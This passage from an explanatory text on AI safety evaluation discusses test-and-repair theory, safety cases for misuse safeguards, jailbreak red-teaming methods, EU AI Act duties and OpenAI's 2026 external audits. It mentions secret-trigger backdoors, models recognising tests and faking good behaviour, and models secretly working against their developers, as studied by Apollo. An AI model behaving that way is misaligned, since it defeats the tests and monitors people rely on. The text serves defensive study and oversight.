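The reasons for choosing testing or prevention can conflict. Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune an assistant on its message archive. A leak would be irreversible, which favours prevention through private fine-tuning, but this can make the model much less accurate. Passing an extraction test wouldn't rule out a leak, because a different prompt might still extract messages. The hospital could avoid the trade-off by leaving real messages out of training, if the assistant is good enough without them.

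Majumdar and Chavan examine how far a cycle of testing and repair can go without any other protection. They prove that it will eventually fix every flaw in a fixed, finite set if three conditions hold. Every round of testing must have at least some minimum chance of finding each remaining flaw. Every fix must work. And no later update may undo an earlier fix. If there are N flaws and the minimum chance is ε (here a probability of discovery, not a measure of privacy), then:

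chance that any flaw remains after t rounds ≤ N × (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 flaws and a 1% chance per round of finding each one, getting this limit below 5% takes about 990 rounds, or 19 years at one round a week.

Removing a whole family of flaws with each fix can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose each test picks one of the 1,000 flaws at random. If a fix removes only the flaw that the test found, finding them all takes 7,485 tests on average. If the flaws form 20 equal families and each fix removes an entire family, the average is 72. This is a good reason to repair the software that handles letters rather than block one sentence in one letter.

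The theorem's conditions are hard to meet, though. Testers have almost no chance of finding a backdoor with a secret trigger in any round, so the theorem offers practically no protection against it. Updates can weaken earlier protection, as when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release lost some resistance to jailbreaks. New tools and longer conversations also create new flaws. Majumdar and Chavan show that a system may always have flaws even if each one is eventually fixed. They also note that the guarantee does not protect the first victim when a team learns of a flaw from a real incident.

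The other half of their paper models a contest in which a defender invests in security and an attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. It doesn't compare testing with built-in safeguards. The defender chooses between finding flaws before an attacker does and repairing them faster after a breach. The attacker gives up when:

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value of a breach per unit of time × search productivity) / cost of searching

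In one example, the right-hand side is 4 and the defender starts with both rates at 1, so the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates would deter the attack. Quadrupling the repair rate alone would also deter it, because a flaw is worth less to an attacker if the defender fixes it quickly.

This result applies better to the prankster than to the ex-husband. The model measures the defender's loss by how long a breach lasts, and a blocked calendar causes more trouble every hour. But an ex-husband needs only a minute to read a test result, and repairing the flaw an hour later won't help his ex-wife. For irreversible harms, the model therefore overstates the value of fast repair. Majumdar and Chavan also chose their numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to real attacks.

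### How a safety case joins the evidence

The hospital's managers need more than test reports to decide whether the assistant is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that people can check.

For instance, the hospital might claim that patients can't read one another's records through the assistant. That depends on four smaller claims: the search tool returns only records linked to the login, the links are correct, the assistant has no other way to open the records, and the model doesn't repeat private messages from its training data. Engineers can support these claims by inspecting the code, auditing the links, checking the data flow diagram and using privacy-preserving training methods. When the red team discovers that the mother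 can access her adult son's record, this shows that the claim about links is false, and the hospital can't rely on the main claim until it corrects the links.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to help with a serious attack. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards make the risk tolerable.

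Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the harder argument for an imaginary developer. The developer wants to show that its assistant doesn't increase the expected harm from novices above a chosen threshold. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The argument has five main steps:

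1. Threat-modelling experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would want.
2. Red teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer) and plots how many requests each tester fulfils against the time spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Real bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer only tells them when they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new one.
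4. An "uplift model" estimates how many novices the extra effort would deter, and so how much harm the safeguards prevent.
5. After release, the red team keeps searching. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

As a simplified example of the fourth step, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, and 5% of those who persist long enough succeed. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds 80 days of work.

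| | Days of work needed | Share of novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 20 + 80 = 100 | 10% | 0.5 |

The protected assistant adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 expected successes a year. The developer multiplies this by the expected damage from each success and compares the result with its threshold. The figures are invented, and the full model uses curves because the chance of success rises gradually with time.

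A manager can use an estimate of expected harm to decide whether to release a model, but knowing only that the red team needed 80 days isn't enough. The estimate also shows why 80 days could be enough for one threat and far too little for another.

The estimate depends heavily on expert judgement. Red teaming measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, but experts have to guess how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they could do. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious figures.

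One doubtful assumption in the example is that people make a fixed number of independent attempts each year. A published jailbreak helps every novice at once and may attract people who would otherwise not have tried. It could cut the 80 days to almost nothing and return the expected successes to 2.5 a year, or more if the number of attempts also rises.

Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of this kind. After a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. But the three months depend on their example settings, and they assume the jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts. If a novice could cause the harm within days, a month would be too slow. They leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

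The red team must also be at least as good as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying testers for success, replacing those who do much worse than their peers and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. Testers should have at least as much money and information as a novice attacker, including access to jailbreaks that are for sale. These measures strengthen the argument about novices, but the argument doesn't cover experts or well-funded groups.

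Finally, the model has to behave the same way in the test as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues considered this a reasonable assumption, partly because language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often, which makes the assumption harder to take for granted. A developer relying on this argument today would need newer evidence.

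### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act includes binding duties to prevent failures and to test for them. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to track where their data came from, examine it for biases and gaps, and make sure it is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. Neither article prescribes a particular method, such as differential privacy or red teaming.

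These duties are law, but they don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding which emergency patients need care first, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. If our hospital were in the EU, an assistant that only booked appointments would probably fall into neither group, but one that assessed symptoms might fall into one of them.

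Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They would normally fall on the company that made the hospital's base model, if that model is powerful enough, and not on the hospital.

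An accompanying Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the code specifies when developers need an independent assessment. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 also bind developers that don't sign.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Threat modelling belongs mainly to mapping, red teaming to measuring, and the choice of safeguards to managing. Governing means deciding who is responsible for all this, including, at the hospital, who can delay a release after a bad finding.

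The independent assessments announced in the US in autumn 2026 also began with a voluntary promise. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in which, NPR reports, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The document signalled that the government wouldn't regulate the companies for now.

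On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would assess its systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking this work to the White House accord. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

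Apollo's assessment resembles part of a safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, says Apollo will examine four claims about models secretly working against their developers: that training didn't encourage this behaviour, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A clean red-team result would support only the claim about tests, so Apollo also needs training data, logs and access to the monitors.

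Outsiders can judge these claims only if they see enough of the evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges in its announcement that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

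OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before outsiders publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among seven principles the company published in September. A delay is reasonable if publication would give attackers a working method, but the public has to trust the company to fix the problem in the meantime.

Financial dependence can also compromise an assessor. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessors are small and depend on the companies they assess. They compare this with the case of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

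By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo can't demand more access under the White House accord, which is voluntary, but its agreement with OpenAI allows it to publish a list of the questions it couldn't assess.
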